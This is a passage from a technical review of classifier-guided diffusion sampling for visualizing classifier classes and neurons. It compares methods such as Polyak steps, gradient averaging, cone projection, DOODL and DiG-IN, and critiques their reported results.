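Roughness also slows convergence. A sampler holds its direction constant within each step, which causes errors if the guidance changes direction quickly. Shen and colleagues bound the error of a DDIM run by a multiple of $(1+L)h$, where $L$ measures how fast the guided direction changes and $h$ is the largest step in noise level. An ordinary classifier therefore tends to need smaller steps for the same accuracy.

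### Transformed copies and adaptive steps

Averaging the score over many noisy copies of $\hat{x}_0$ would imitate the smoothing in the theorem. Shen and colleagues argue that images have too many dimensions for this to work with a practical number of copies, so they average over random shifts, resizings, colour changes and cut-out patches instead. With ten transformations, the colour and shape of the birds began to appear in the ResNet-50's accumulated gradients.

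Ten augmented copies of the image require ten forward and backward passes through the classifier, but only one backward pass through the denoiser if their scores are averaged before backpropagation. Random colour changes are a poor choice of augmentation for a unit that responds to one shade of yellow.

Their second remedy, the Polyak step size, addresses slow convergence. With $g = \nabla_{x_t} s(\hat{x}_0)$, the guided update becomes

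$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} + \eta\,\frac{\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g .$$

The Polyak rule takes a step of length $\eta\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert/\lVert g\rVert$, so a weak gradient produces a long step. In a 50-step run with a face model whose unguided samples mostly looked right, the Polyak rule turned faces to the left, but FreeDoM failed to do so.

The same property is risky for a feature that is inactive at the start, because a nearly zero gradient would cause an enormous step. Limiting the length of the push prevents this. The original Polyak rule has the remaining distance to the best value in the numerator, so its steps can shrink near the goal. Here the numerator uses the length of the predicted noise instead, which stays roughly constant, so a cap on the score is still necessary.

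Shen and colleagues added both remedies to FreeDoM and compared the two versions on faces. Lower is better in every column.

| Objective | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, with remedies | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

With an ImageNet model and text objectives, the score for how well images matched the text rose from 25.9 to 27.7, as measured by a larger CLIP model than the one that guided sampling. These results come from using both remedies together, so the contribution of each is unclear. None of the objectives was a neuron or an ordinary class output. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training.

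### Averaging the gradient over sampling steps

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, average the gradient over time steps instead of over copies. They trained two small classifiers to recognize the label "female" in face photographs, one on clean images and one on noisy images. The clean-trained classifier's accuracy fell to chance before the noise reached level 100 of 400. Giving it the predicted clean image restored much of its accuracy, but its gradient still changed faster from step to step than the noise-trained classifier's.

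Their fix replaces each gradient $g$ with a running average $v$, which starts at zero:

$$v \leftarrow \gamma v + (1-\gamma)\,g, \qquad \gamma = 0.99 .$$

In the average, randomly directed components of the gradients partly cancel, while persistent ones accumulate. If successive gradients were independent, averaging would reduce their random part about 14-fold. The average starts from zero and takes 69 steps to reach half strength, which also weakens the earliest guidance, when the gradients are least reliable.

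On a plot of gradient stability, the averaged gradients came close to those of the noise-trained classifier. That is weak evidence, because the update allows $v$ to move only 1% of the way towards each new gradient, so even meaningless gradients would look stable. The generated images provide a better test:

| Dataset | Class accuracy | FID to real images of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Small face photographs | Not stated for the best setting | 13.9, better than with the noise-trained classifier |
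| Synthetic images of sports balls | 91.1% (29.6% unguided) | 18.5 (155.2 unguided) |
| Larger face photographs | Over 99% | 7.5 points better than unguided |

Vaeth and colleagues measured accuracy with the same classifier that guided the images, so adversarial changes could have inflated it. On the larger faces, accuracy exceeded 99% although male faces changed only slightly. The improved FID suggests that some of the change was real. Still, distinguishing two labels or three kinds of ball is much easier than visualizing one of a thousand classes, and they tested only one classifier architecture.

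Keeping the average takes almost no extra computation, though computing the gradients still requires backpropagating through the denoiser, which uses a lot of memory. The drawback is that the average lags behind the current gradient. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the gradients in $v$ are on average about 99 steps old, a quarter of a 400-step run. The choice of $\gamma$ also depends on the number of steps. In a 50-step run, $v$ would reach only 39% of full strength at $\gamma = 0.99$, and $\gamma \approx 0.92$ would average over the same fraction of the run as 0.99 does over 400 steps. An Adam-style variant, which also divides by the gradient's recent size, was less stable at high noise.

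### Calibration and a smoother classifier

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) smooth the classifier itself in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*. They also use calibration to judge which classifier will guide well. If a classifier is calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the images it gives a 0.8 probability of belonging to a class do belong to it.

Over a 250-step run on ImageNet, the noise-trained classifier of Dhariwal and Nichol had an average calibration error of 0.51 and produced images with an FID of 8.27. An ordinary ResNet had an average error of 0.35 and an FID of 7.17. Using the ResNet first and switching to the noise-trained classifier for the last 50 steps lowered the error to 0.28 and the FID to 6.94.

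This is weaker evidence against noise-trained classifiers than it seems, because the denoiser in Ma and colleagues' algorithm also receives the class label. The diffusion model can therefore already generate the class, and the classifier only has to refine the image. FID then measures how realistic the result looks, but it is a poor measure of which class features came from the classifier. Ye and colleagues measured the class of the images instead, and the noise-trained classifier still beat an ordinary one with four recurrence passes.

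Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. A classifier that gives every image a probability of 0.001 for each of a thousand equally common classes is perfectly calibrated, but its gradient is zero everywhere. Ma and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log-probability converges to the true gradient when they assume that the probabilities converge and stay smooth enough.

Their practical changes are easy to try. The rows below have different starting points, so only the two values within a row are comparable.

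| Change | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the predicted clean image instead of the noisy one | 8.61 | 7.17 |
| Replace ReLU activations with softplus | 7.17 | 6.61 |
| Lower the marginal temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 6.20 | 5.27 |
| Strengthen guidance in the middle of sampling | 5.57 | 5.24 |

ReLU, the usual activation function, has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The softplus function $\tfrac{1}{b}\log(1+e^{bx})$ smooths this jump, and Ma and colleagues got the best result with $b = 3$. Replacing ReLU with softplus also changes the network's activations. At an input of zero, ReLU gives 0 and softplus with $b = 3$ gives 0.23, and such differences spread through the later layers. Someone visualizing a unit can take gradients from a softplus copy of the network but should measure the unit's activation on the original.

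The temperature change modifies the class score to

$$s(x) = \tau_1 a_y - \log \sum_j \exp(\tau_2 a_j),$$

where $a_j$ is the logit of class $j$. With both temperatures at 1, this is the log-probability, whose gradient fades once the target class dominates. With $\tau_1 = 1$ and $\tau_2 = 0.5$, about half of the logit's gradient remains. In one example, a dog's outline faded from the ordinary gradient over the last 50 steps but stayed visible with the lower $\tau_2$. The change also weakens the comparison with rival classes, so the image may show more features that the target shares with its neighbours.

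Combining the changes lowered the FID from 7.17 to 5.19 at the same running time, whereas a second or third recurrence pass left it above 7. The method is fast partly because it stops the gradient at $\hat{x}_0$, but this also means the denoiser no longer filters the gradient. That is riskier with an unconditional prior, because the denoiser then has no class label to guide the image.

The abstract claims improvements of up to 20% across three diffusion models. For two of them, EDM and DiT, the reported FIDs improved by only 5.5% to 7.5%. The third improved far more, with its FID falling from 5.91 without guidance to 2.19, compared with 2.97 for the noise-trained classifier. None of these figures measures how faithfully the images explain the classifier.

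### Scoring a sharper prediction

Early in sampling, the gradient can also mislead because the predicted clean image is blurry. *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the one-step prediction with a short sampling run. The method takes $n$ deterministic steps, usually four or five, from $x_t$ to a clean image, computes the score there and carries the gradient back to $x_t$. The main sampler then uses that gradient to guide its own step, and the short run is discarded.

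Ordinary backpropagation would have to keep the denoiser's internal activations for all $n$ steps in memory. The symplectic adjoint method saves only the intermediate images. Write $\bar{x} = x/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $r = \sqrt{1-\alpha}/\sqrt{\alpha}$. A step from noise level $r$ to $r'$ and its backward counterpart are

$$\bar{x}' = \bar{x} + (r'-r)\,\epsilon_\theta, \qquad a = a' + (r'-r)\,J_\epsilon^\top a' ,$$

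where $a$ and $a'$ are the gradients of the score with respect to $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}'$, and $J_\epsilon$ is the derivative of the predicted noise with respect to $\bar{x}$. The method goes backwards through the saved images, runs the denoiser again at each one and applies the second formula. An ordinary adjoint method would reconstruct the images approximately, which is inaccurate with so few steps. For this simple solver, gradient checkpointing, a standard feature of deep-learning libraries, gives the same result.

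Memory use stays close to that of a single step, but running time grows in proportion to $n$. With four steps, each guidance gradient takes about 12 denoiser passes (four forward, four repeated and four backward), compared with two for the one-step prediction.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion and a face model. In style matching, its loss was 386.6, compared with 482.7 for FreeDoM, and the images also matched their prompts better. Face identity improved only slightly, from 0.602 to 0.574 (lower is better). In a separate style test, increasing $n$ beyond 4 brought no significant improvement. The style comparison used only five reference images and four prompts. A classifier unit may also react differently to blur.

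The lemma they use to justify the extra steps is false even for data from a standard normal distribution. It says that the average distance from the prediction to the possible clean images never grows with $n$, but when $\alpha_t = 0.25$, a full deterministic run ends about 15% farther from those images, on average, than the one-step prediction does. The extra steps more likely help because the short run produces a sharp image close to the sampler's final output. The classifier still scores only a single image, so this method doesn't give the exact gradient for the tilted distribution.

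### Choosing a diffusion model by what it predicts

Lee and Lee trace some failures to what the diffusion network predicts. Most published models predict the noise $\epsilon$, but others predict the clean image $x$ or a velocity $v = x - \epsilon$. In Lee and Lee's notation, the noisy image is $z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$, so $t = 0$ is pure noise and $t = 1$ is the clean image.

| Network output | Recovered clean image | Factor on the network's error | Factor at $t = 0.01$ |
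|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $(z_t - (1-t)\,\epsilon_\theta)/t$ | $(1-t)/t$ | 99 |
| Velocity | $z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ | $1-t$ | 0.99 |
| Clean image | $x_\theta$ | $1$ | 1 |

Lee and Lee conclude from the corresponding bounds on the gradient that adversarial gradients are about 10,000 times more probable with noise prediction than with clean-image prediction at $t = 0.01$. This factor comes from $1/t^2$, not from a measurement, and assumes that all the networks' derivatives have a size of order one and that the classifier's gradient varies equally in each case. If that size is exactly one, their formula gives about 40,000. They credit the underlying formula to Shen and colleagues, but the main text of that paper doesn't contain it.

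The bounds also leave out a cancellation. When $z_t$ is almost all noise, a good network predicts nearly $z_t$, so the numerator in the first row is already small before it is divided by $t$. Three perfect networks would give the same clean image and the same gradient. The factor therefore describes how badly errors could grow, and finding out how often they do requires testing trained models.

Lee and Lee's bird test compared DiT, which predicts noise, with JiT, which predicts clean images. A fairer comparison is between DiT and SiT, which predicts velocity but has the same architecture and also works on compressed images. At about the same classifier accuracy, SiT's FID to real birds was 34.7, against 38.1 for DiT. However, velocity prediction does not guarantee stability. The FID of PixelFlow, another velocity model, improved from 44.1 to 36.2 under moderate guidance and then worsened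 to 47.7 under strong guidance.

DiT also repeated similar poses and uniform dark backgrounds for some species when guidance was strong. A viewer could easily mistake such a background for something the unit responds to.

Switching diffusion models also changes the prior, so the images may differ for reasons unrelated to gradient quality. The bird tests also used the diffusion models' own class labels to steer towards a broad bird category, while the external classifier guided the images towards a particular species. The tests therefore don't show how well JiT would work for a hidden unit without a label.

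### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

For the failed ladybug example, Augustin and colleagues added a second classifier that was adversarially robust, meaning it had been trained on images altered to fool it. The gradients of robust classifiers tend to show recognizable shapes. These classifiers are also less accurate, so the classifier that someone wants to explain is usually not robust. The method, called cone projection, turns the robust classifier's gradient towards that of the classifier being explained.

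Let $v$ be the gradient of the explained classifier and $w$ the gradient of the robust helper, both for the same class and both carried back through the denoiser. The user chooses an angle $\varphi$ below 90 degrees:

1. If $w$ lies within $\varphi$ of $v$, use $w$ unchanged.
2. Otherwise, compute $w_\perp$, the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$, and form
$$u = \cos\varphi\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \sin\varphi\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert} .$$
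3. Use $\langle u, w\rangle\,u$, the projection of $w$ onto the edge of the cone around $v$.

Augustin and colleagues argue that a small enough step along the projected gradient always raises the explained classifier's log-probability, because the projected gradient lies within 90 degrees of $v$. But with the printed formula, if $w$ lies more than $90 + \varphi$ degrees from $v$, then $\langle u, w\rangle$ is negative and the step lowers the log-probability. Code should set the projected gradient to zero in that case.

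The sampler rescales the result to length 1 before using it. It starts from a half-noised version of the photograph and subtracts the gradient of the distance to the original, rescaled the same way. This rescaling let Augustin and colleagues use the same strengths, 0.1 for the classifier and 0.15 for the distance, across images and classifiers.

With cone projection, the Swin transformer produced a realistic weevil at a probability of 0.99. When a ringlet butterfly was changed into a monarch, the probability of the monarch class was 0.47 with Swin's own gradient and 0.98 with cone projection.

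The obvious worry is that the helper determines what appears in the image. Whenever the angle between the two gradients exceeds $\varphi$, the update lies on the edge of the cone, and $\varphi$ fixes how much of it comes from the helper. The helper's part, perpendicular to $v$, makes up 25% of the update's squared length for a 30-degree cone and 75% for a 60-degree cone. Even 25% may be enough to determine what a person sees, since the denoiser is more likely to preserve the helper's coherent shapes than the noisy part of $v$.

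So the picture may show what a robust classifier associates with "weevil", while the explained classifier only has to agree, which is a weaker condition. Replacing the explained classifier with one that has random weights would help show whether this is happening. Cone projection also needs a robust helper trained on the same classes, and it can't visualize a hidden neuron, because the helper has no matching neuron.

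### A filter that needs no robust helper

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, use the diffusion model itself as the check. Their method works with latent diffusion models that accept a class label or a prompt. The difference between such a model's predictions with and without the condition $y$ provides an implicit classifier gradient,

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}} ,$$

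with the compressed image in place of $x_t$. The filter divides this gradient and the explained classifier's gradient into small patches and measures the angle between them in each patch. It keeps the explained classifier's gradient where the angle is below a threshold and sets it to zero elsewhere.

Unlike cone projection, the filter adds no direction from a helper to the classifier's gradient, but it does determine which parts of that gradient remain. Suppose a classifier recognizes a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. If the diffusion model's representation of the fish doesn't include fingers, the filter may remove the evidence the user hoped to find. The choice of label or prompt matters for the same reason, and many hidden units have no obvious label or prompt.

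### Matching the symptom to a fix

Several of these problems produce similar images. To tell them apart, it helps to save the unguided sample from the same starting noise and to log the score and gradient at every step. The cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive steps shows how quickly the direction changes. The table's links between symptoms and fixes are inferred from how the methods work, and nobody has tested them together on classifier units.

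| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The activation is high, but the image looks almost the same as the unguided one | Adversarial gradient | Average over transformed copies. For a class output, also try the patch filter or cone projection. |
| The gradient's direction changes sharply between neighbouring steps | Rough classifier | Use a moving average, with $\gamma$ matched to the number of steps. |
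| The class probability is close to 1 midway, and the gradient fades | Saturated log-probability | Lower $\tau_2$, or use the logit with a cap. |
| The predicted clean image scores high, but the finished image scores low | Blurred one-step prediction | Estimate the clean image in two to four steps. |
| A short run misses the target, but a longer one reaches it | Slow convergence | Use more sampling steps, or Polyak steps with a length limit. |
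| Strong early guidance breaks the image or repeats one pose and background | Amplified errors in the clean-image prediction | Weaken early guidance, or try a model that predicts the clean image. |
| The image looks convincing only with a helper or filter | Content shaped by the helper or the diffusion model | Compare runs with and without it at the same activation, and name it in the caption. |

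## Optimizing the starting noise through the whole sampler

Pan and colleagues use short sampling runs to give the classifier a sharper image than the one-step prediction, but this image still differs from the one the main sampler produces. Latent optimization removes this mismatch by having the classifier score the finished image.

With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM and a fixed prompt, that image is a function of the starting noise, $x = R(z_T)$, where $R$ stands for all the sampling steps and, in a latent diffusion model, the decoder. One update has four steps:

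1. Run the sampler from $z_T$ to the end and decode the result.
2. Compute the score $s(x)$ of the finished image.
3. Backpropagate from the score through the classifier, the decoder and every sampling step to $z_T$.
4. Move $z_T$ a little in the direction that raises the score, and start again.

### What the gradient does on its way back

The gradient at the starting noise is a long product,

$$\nabla_{z_T} s = J_T^\top \cdots J_2^\top J_1^\top J_D^\top\, \nabla_x s(x),$$

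where $J_D$ is the derivative of the decoder and $J_t$ that of one sampling step. For DDIM,

$$J_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\; I + \left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}}\right)\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}.$$

The term with the identity matrix $I$ gives the gradient a direct path around the denoiser. Augustin and colleagues compare it to the skip connections that make very deep networks trainable. (Their appendix prints a different coefficient for the denoiser's part, about half the correct size when $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Their pseudocode has the correct DDIM step.)

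Let $J$ be the derivative of the whole function $R$. A small step of size $\eta$ on the noise changes the image by about

$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J J^\top\, \nabla_x s(x),$$

whereas gradient ascent on pixels changes it by $\eta\,\nabla_x s(x)$. If the sampler hardly ever varies some pattern, $J$ is small in that direction and the factor $JJ^\top$ suppresses the pattern twice.

The suppression is only partial. In a diffusion model that works on pixels, the starting noise has as many numbers as the image, and an ideal deterministic sampler can produce practically any image from some starting noise. An unrestricted search over noise therefore has the same maxima as a search over pixels, including the meaningless ones. The results stay natural only if the search starts from a good point, stops early enough and stays within the noise that the sampler would normally receive.

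*DMPlug* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a short sampler. Optimizing the starting noise to reproduce a given image went much faster for a natural photograph than for random noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. When the target was a photograph with added noise, the result first approached the clean photograph and later reproduced the noise too. So leaving the sampler unmodified doesn't keep the result among natural images when the optimization runs long enough, although the paper argues elsewhere that it does.

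Stable Diffusion offers somewhat more protection because its decoder can reach only a small part of the pixel space. For a 512×512 image, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers and the image has 786,432.

### Fitting the gradient into memory

Backpropagating through a complete run takes far more memory than backpropagating through the four or five steps that Pan and colleagues use. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) estimate that backpropagating through 50 steps of a large diffusion model would take nearly a terabyte of memory.

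Gradient checkpointing reduces this memory use by doing more computation. As in the method of Pan and colleagues, the program saves only the intermediate latents $z_T, z_{T-1}, \dots, z_0$ and runs the denoiser again at each one during the backward pass. The gradient is exact, and each step takes three denoiser passes instead of two.

Wallace and colleagues instead avoid storing the latents with EDICT, an exactly invertible version of the diffusion sampler. EDICT carries two copies of the latent, $x_t$ and $y_t$, and uses each one to update the other:

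$$x' = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t, t), \qquad y' = a_t y_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x', t),$$

$$x_{t-1} = p\,x' + (1-p)\,y', \qquad y_{t-1} = p\,y' + (1-p)\,x_{t-1}.$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed coefficients for each step, and the mixing with $p = 0.93$ keeps the two copies from drifting apart. Every line changes one copy using only the other. The backward pass can therefore solve the lines in reverse order to recover $x_t$ and $y_t$ from $x_{t-1}$ and $y_{t-1}$, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

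If the program saves the latent at every step, checkpointing takes three denoiser passes per step, while EDICT takes six because it evaluates the denoiser for both copies. A Stable Diffusion latent takes only about 65 kilobytes, so saving all 50 needs about 3 megabytes. Their objection that checkpointing multiplies the computation of the backward pass by the number of steps if memory stays constant is true if the program saves only the starting noise and has to rerun the sampler for every step.

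EDICT also requires high numerical precision. The mixing shrinks the difference between the two copies by 13.5% per step, and undoing 50 such steps would by itself magnify rounding errors in that difference about 1,400-fold. A checkpointed DDIM sampler is simpler for visualizing a unit from random noise. EDICT is more attractive for editing a real photograph, because running it backwards gives a starting noise that reproduces the photograph.

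### Keeping the noise typical

A diffusion model is trained to start from Gaussian noise. In many dimensions, nearly all Gaussian vectors have almost the same length. With 16,384 entries, the length is about 128, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Nothing in gradient ascent keeps the starting noise near this length, and if it reaches a length of 140, it is an input that the denoiser was never trained on.

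DOODL, the method of Wallace and colleagues, therefore rescales the noise after every update:

$$z_T \leftarrow \frac{\lVert z_T^{(0)}\rVert}{\lVert z_T\rVert}\; z_T ,$$

where $z_T^{(0)}$ is the noise from the original random draw. It also averages EDICT's two copies at this point. The printed algorithm leaves out both operations, so anyone copying it has to add them.

DOODL also averages the loss over 16 random crops of the finished image, limits each entry of the gradient step to a magnitude of 0.001, applies momentum of 0.9 and adds Gaussian noise of variance 0.0001. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry, which equals the largest step that momentum can build up from the limited gradients. The gradient steps outweigh the noise only because they keep pointing in similar directions, while the random steps partly cancel.

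Penalizing $\lVert z_T\rVert^2$ would be a poor substitute for rescaling. It follows from the Gaussian density, but that density is highest at zero, and no random draw comes anywhere near zero. A better penalty uses the density of the length $r = \lVert z_T\rVert$ itself. In $d$ dimensions, its logarithm is

$$(d-1)\log r - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 + \text{constant},$$

which peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$. This allows small changes of length, whereas rescaling allows none.

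A vector can have the right length and still be atypical. A vector of 16,384 ones, for example, has length 128 but almost no chance of being drawn by a sampler. The optimizer can write a smooth pattern into the noise without changing its length, so the mean of each channel and the correlation between neighbouring entries are also worth logging.

There is also a principled way to stay within the prior. If $z_T$ is Gaussian, weighting each noise vector by $\exp(\beta s(R(z_T)))$ gives exactly the tilted distribution over finished images. The following update samples from it, given small steps and a long enough run:

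$$z_T \leftarrow z_T + \eta\,\big(\beta\,\nabla_{z_T} s(R(z_T)) - z_T\big) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The term $-z_T$ shortens the vector and the fresh noise lengthens it, so together they hold its length near the typical value. Because the classifier scores only finished images, the averaging error of EnergyDPS doesn't arise. The drawback is cost, since every update needs a complete sampling run and the chain may need very many of them to get from one kind of image to another. DOODL resembles this update, but its clipping and momentum mean that its images don't follow a tilt with a known $\beta$.

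### DOODL against one-step guidance

Wallace and colleagues compared DOODL with guidance on the predicted clean image, using Stable Diffusion for both. In the experiment closest to visualizing a class, they guided the images with classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types, many of which Stable Diffusion can't draw from their names. The values below are changes in FID from the unguided images, so negative values are improvements.

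| Guidance | Birds | Dogs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL | −3.2% | −5.3% | −0.4% |
| One-step guidance | +6.1% | +0.27% | +13.7% |

DOODL did better on all three, but its improvements are small, and with only four seeds the FID is an uncertain estimate. The result for aircraft shows almost no change. Wallace and colleagues suggest that aircraft types differ mainly in subtle structure, with little texture for the gradient to use.

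DOODL also used CLIP to make images match difficult prompts. On two groups of prompts, a CLIP model trained on different data gave DOODL's images match scores 3.1% and 2.6% higher than those of images from one-step guidance. On the group with more implausible scenes, human raters judged DOODL's images to match the prompt 6% more often than those from one-step guidance.

The largest difference appeared when the image had to place a particular dog from a photograph in a new setting. Most raters accepted 14% of DOODL's images, compared with 1% of those from one-step guidance and 2% of the unguided ones. This objective took five times as many updates as the others.

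The two methods performed about equally on another objective. Wallace and colleagues maximized the output of a network that predicts how attractive people find an image, an early case of what is now called reward-based noise optimization. Raters preferred DOODL's image in 48% of comparisons and the one-step image in 45%. Wallace and colleagues also observed that DOODL warps the content more often. They suspect that vivid colour and contrast, which seem to raise the network's output, don't require a precise gradient. By the same reasoning, the extra computation would be hard to justify for a unit that responds to a colour or a simple texture.

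None of these comparisons gives the methods equal computation. One-step guidance needs one sampling run per image and DOODL needs many, so a fairer test would use the computation DOODL spends on one image to generate several with one-step guidance, then keep the best. The one-step baseline also ran without the repeated correction that greatly improved it in Ye and colleagues' tests.

### DiG-IN also optimizes the conditioning

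DiG-IN, the framework of Augustin and colleagues, runs Stable Diffusion with checkpointed DDIM and optimizes the text conditioning together with the starting noise.

At every sampling step, Stable Diffusion normally runs the denoiser twice, once with the encoded prompt $C$ and once with $\varnothing$, the encoding of an empty text (the null token). Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference:

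$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C_t) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C_t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing_t)\big).$$

DiG-IN gives each step its own $C_t$ and $\varnothing_t$. All the copies start identical, and the Adam optimizer then adjusts them along with $z_T$. The settings below come from the paper's appendix, except the last row, which is calculated from them.

| Setting | Comparing two classifiers | Editing photographs (classes and neurons) |
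|---|---|---|
| Sampling steps | 25 | 20 |
| Updates | 15 | 20 |
| Learning rate, conditioning and null tokens | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate, starting noise | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| Classifier-free guidance strength $w$ | 3 | 3 |
| Random crops per update | 16 | 16 |
| Denoiser passes for the optimization | 2,250 | 2,400 |

An ordinary 25-step sample takes 50 denoiser passes, so one run of the first kind costs as much as 45 samples.

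DiG-IN's learning rates let the conditioning change far more than the starting noise. Adam moves each number by roughly the learning rate per update, so over 15 updates an entry of the starting noise, typically about 1 in size, can move by only about 0.004, while an entry of the conditioning can move by almost 0.4. The conditioning also has nearly 3 million entries (77 positions of 768 numbers, with two encodings at each of 25 steps), compared with 16,384 for the noise. DiG-IN is therefore closer to a search for conditioning that no written prompt could produce than to a search for a starting noise.

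The noise therefore stays typical without any rescaling. The conditioning can become atypical instead, because nothing keeps $C_t$ close to the encoding of a real text, and the diffusion model was trained only on such encodings. Few updates and a good starting prompt limit how far $C_t$ can move away from them.

Averaging over crops improves the classifier's gradient. Augustin and colleagues show this for a photograph of a house finch and the target class "goldfinch". The plain gradient of a vision transformer was noisy and spread over the whole picture. Averaging it over 32 crops with a little added noise concentrated it on the bird, but ten times as much noise made it too coarse to use.

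### Four neurons for water

For neurons, Augustin and colleagues studied the last layer before the class outputs of a large ResNet variant. A neuron has no name to put into a prompt, so they find one automatically:

1. Collect the five training images that activate the neuron most.
2. Ask CogAgent, a model that answers questions about images, to list the important objects in them.
3. Generate eight images of each object with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by its name.
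4. Start the optimization from the object with the highest average activation.

Four of the neurons responded to some kind of water. After optimization, each neuron's images showed a different type of water, and images made for one neuron did not strongly activate the other three. The next table gives activations for two neurons that started from the word "water" and one that started from "hill", with two images in each cell.

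| Neuron | Starting word | Top training images | Prompt alone | After optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | water | 7.95, 7.24 | 0.02, 2.12 | 17.61, 16.42 |
| 798 | water | 5.84, 5.31 | 0.81, 0.35 | 10.66, 12.83 |
| 90 | hill | 7.57, 5.89 | 0.23, 2.51 | 7.90, 15.13 |

The word "water" alone barely activates either water neuron, so a method that searches only for a short prompt would probably have missed the pattern. Since both runs began with the same word, the classifier's gradient must have caused much of the difference between the results.

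Augustin and colleagues repeated the comparison with four neurons for reddish sand and four for leaves. The chosen neuron's average activation was between 12.8 and 19.9, while the highest average among its three neighbours was between 0.7 and 3.7. This confirms that the neurons respond to different images, but not that they respond to the visible difference, because an adversarial pattern made for one neuron would also fail to activate its neighbours.

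For each of another 16 neurons, the generated images had a higher average activation than the best training image, by a factor of 1.03 to 2.1. Augustin and colleagues consider this an advantage, but an image that activates a neuron twice as strongly as any training photograph may also exaggerate the pattern. Stopping at the photographs' activation level would make the generated images and photographs easier to compare. Augustin and colleagues chose these 16 neurons as examples of coherent concepts, so the set doesn't show how often the method produces a clear image for an arbitrary neuron.

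They also aim to show one concept per neuron, not every concept it responds to. For a neuron that responds to both foam and snow, the images would show whichever one the fourth step above selected.

### Raising and lowering a neuron in a real photograph

A neuron counterfactual starts from a photograph instead of random noise. An inversion method first finds a starting noise and a null token for each step that together reproduce the photograph. DiG-IN then changes the activation of neuron $n$ while protecting the main object:

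$$\max\;\; \phi_n(x) - w_1\,\lVert S_1 \odot (z_0 - \hat z)\rVert^2 - w_2\,\lVert S_2 \odot (x - \hat x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\phi_n$ is the activation, $\hat x$ is the photograph and $\hat z$ is its encoding. The masks $S_1$ and $S_2$ are close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the background can change freely. Flipping the sign of the first term makes the optimization lower the activation.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to neurons of a ResNet50 that an earlier study had labelled spurious because they respond to a class's usual background. Raising one neuron's activation in photographs of fiddler crabs added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. Across six photographs, lowering it cut the probability of "fiddler crab" from 0.86–0.99 to 0.00–0.34, though the crab changed very little. Changing a neuron for the prairie chicken had the same effect with dry grass.

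These edits are more informative than a single optimized image because they show the same scene with and without the pattern. Reporting the class probability along with the activation also reveals when a strong activation doesn't help the class. For a neuron associated with bees, raising the activation lowered the probability of "bee" in five of six photographs, in one case from 0.91 to 0.65 as the activation went from 4.1 to 14.6. At activations that high, the new background may have introduced evidence for other classes.

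To check where the activation comes from, Augustin and colleagues computed heat maps for eight neurons and measured the share that fell outside the object. The share was 77% to 86% for the four spurious neurons and 31% to 50% for four neurons that the earlier study had linked to the object. They acknowledge that the method raises these numbers because the optimizer can change only the background, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than the values.

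The unit can also be a direction that combines many neurons. One such direction contributes to the "great white shark" output and responds to water. Increasing its activation in images of a fireboat and an alligator altered the water's surface until the classifier predicted a great white shark, even though neither picture contained a shark.

### The user study concerns classes, not neurons

People have rated DiG-IN only on class counterfactuals, where it must change a photograph from one class to another while altering little else. Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with their earlier cone-projection method. Thirty volunteers each judged up to 30 randomly chosen examples.

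| Judgement | Cone projection | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| The image is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| It shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| It changes mainly the class object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Better of the two overall | 18.1% | 59.5% |

The remaining 22.5% rated the two images equally good. The older method still won on six of the 30 examples.

The random selection left out cases where either method failed to reach a probability of 0.8. The percentages therefore describe the quality of successful runs and don't show which method succeeds more often.

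Besides latent optimization, the methods also differ in their diffusion models and use of prompts. DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion, and the older method uses a model trained on ImageNet. For class changes, DiG-IN puts the name of the target class into the prompt, which often produces the right object before the classifier is used. Optimization then adds the features the classifier still needs to recognize the class. In one example, changing the prompt from one breed of hound to another gave an image with a probability of 0.00 for the new breed, and optimization raised it to 0.99. These ratings are weak evidence of how realistic or clear a neuron's images would be, because a neuron has no class name to put in the prompt.

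### Shorter samplers

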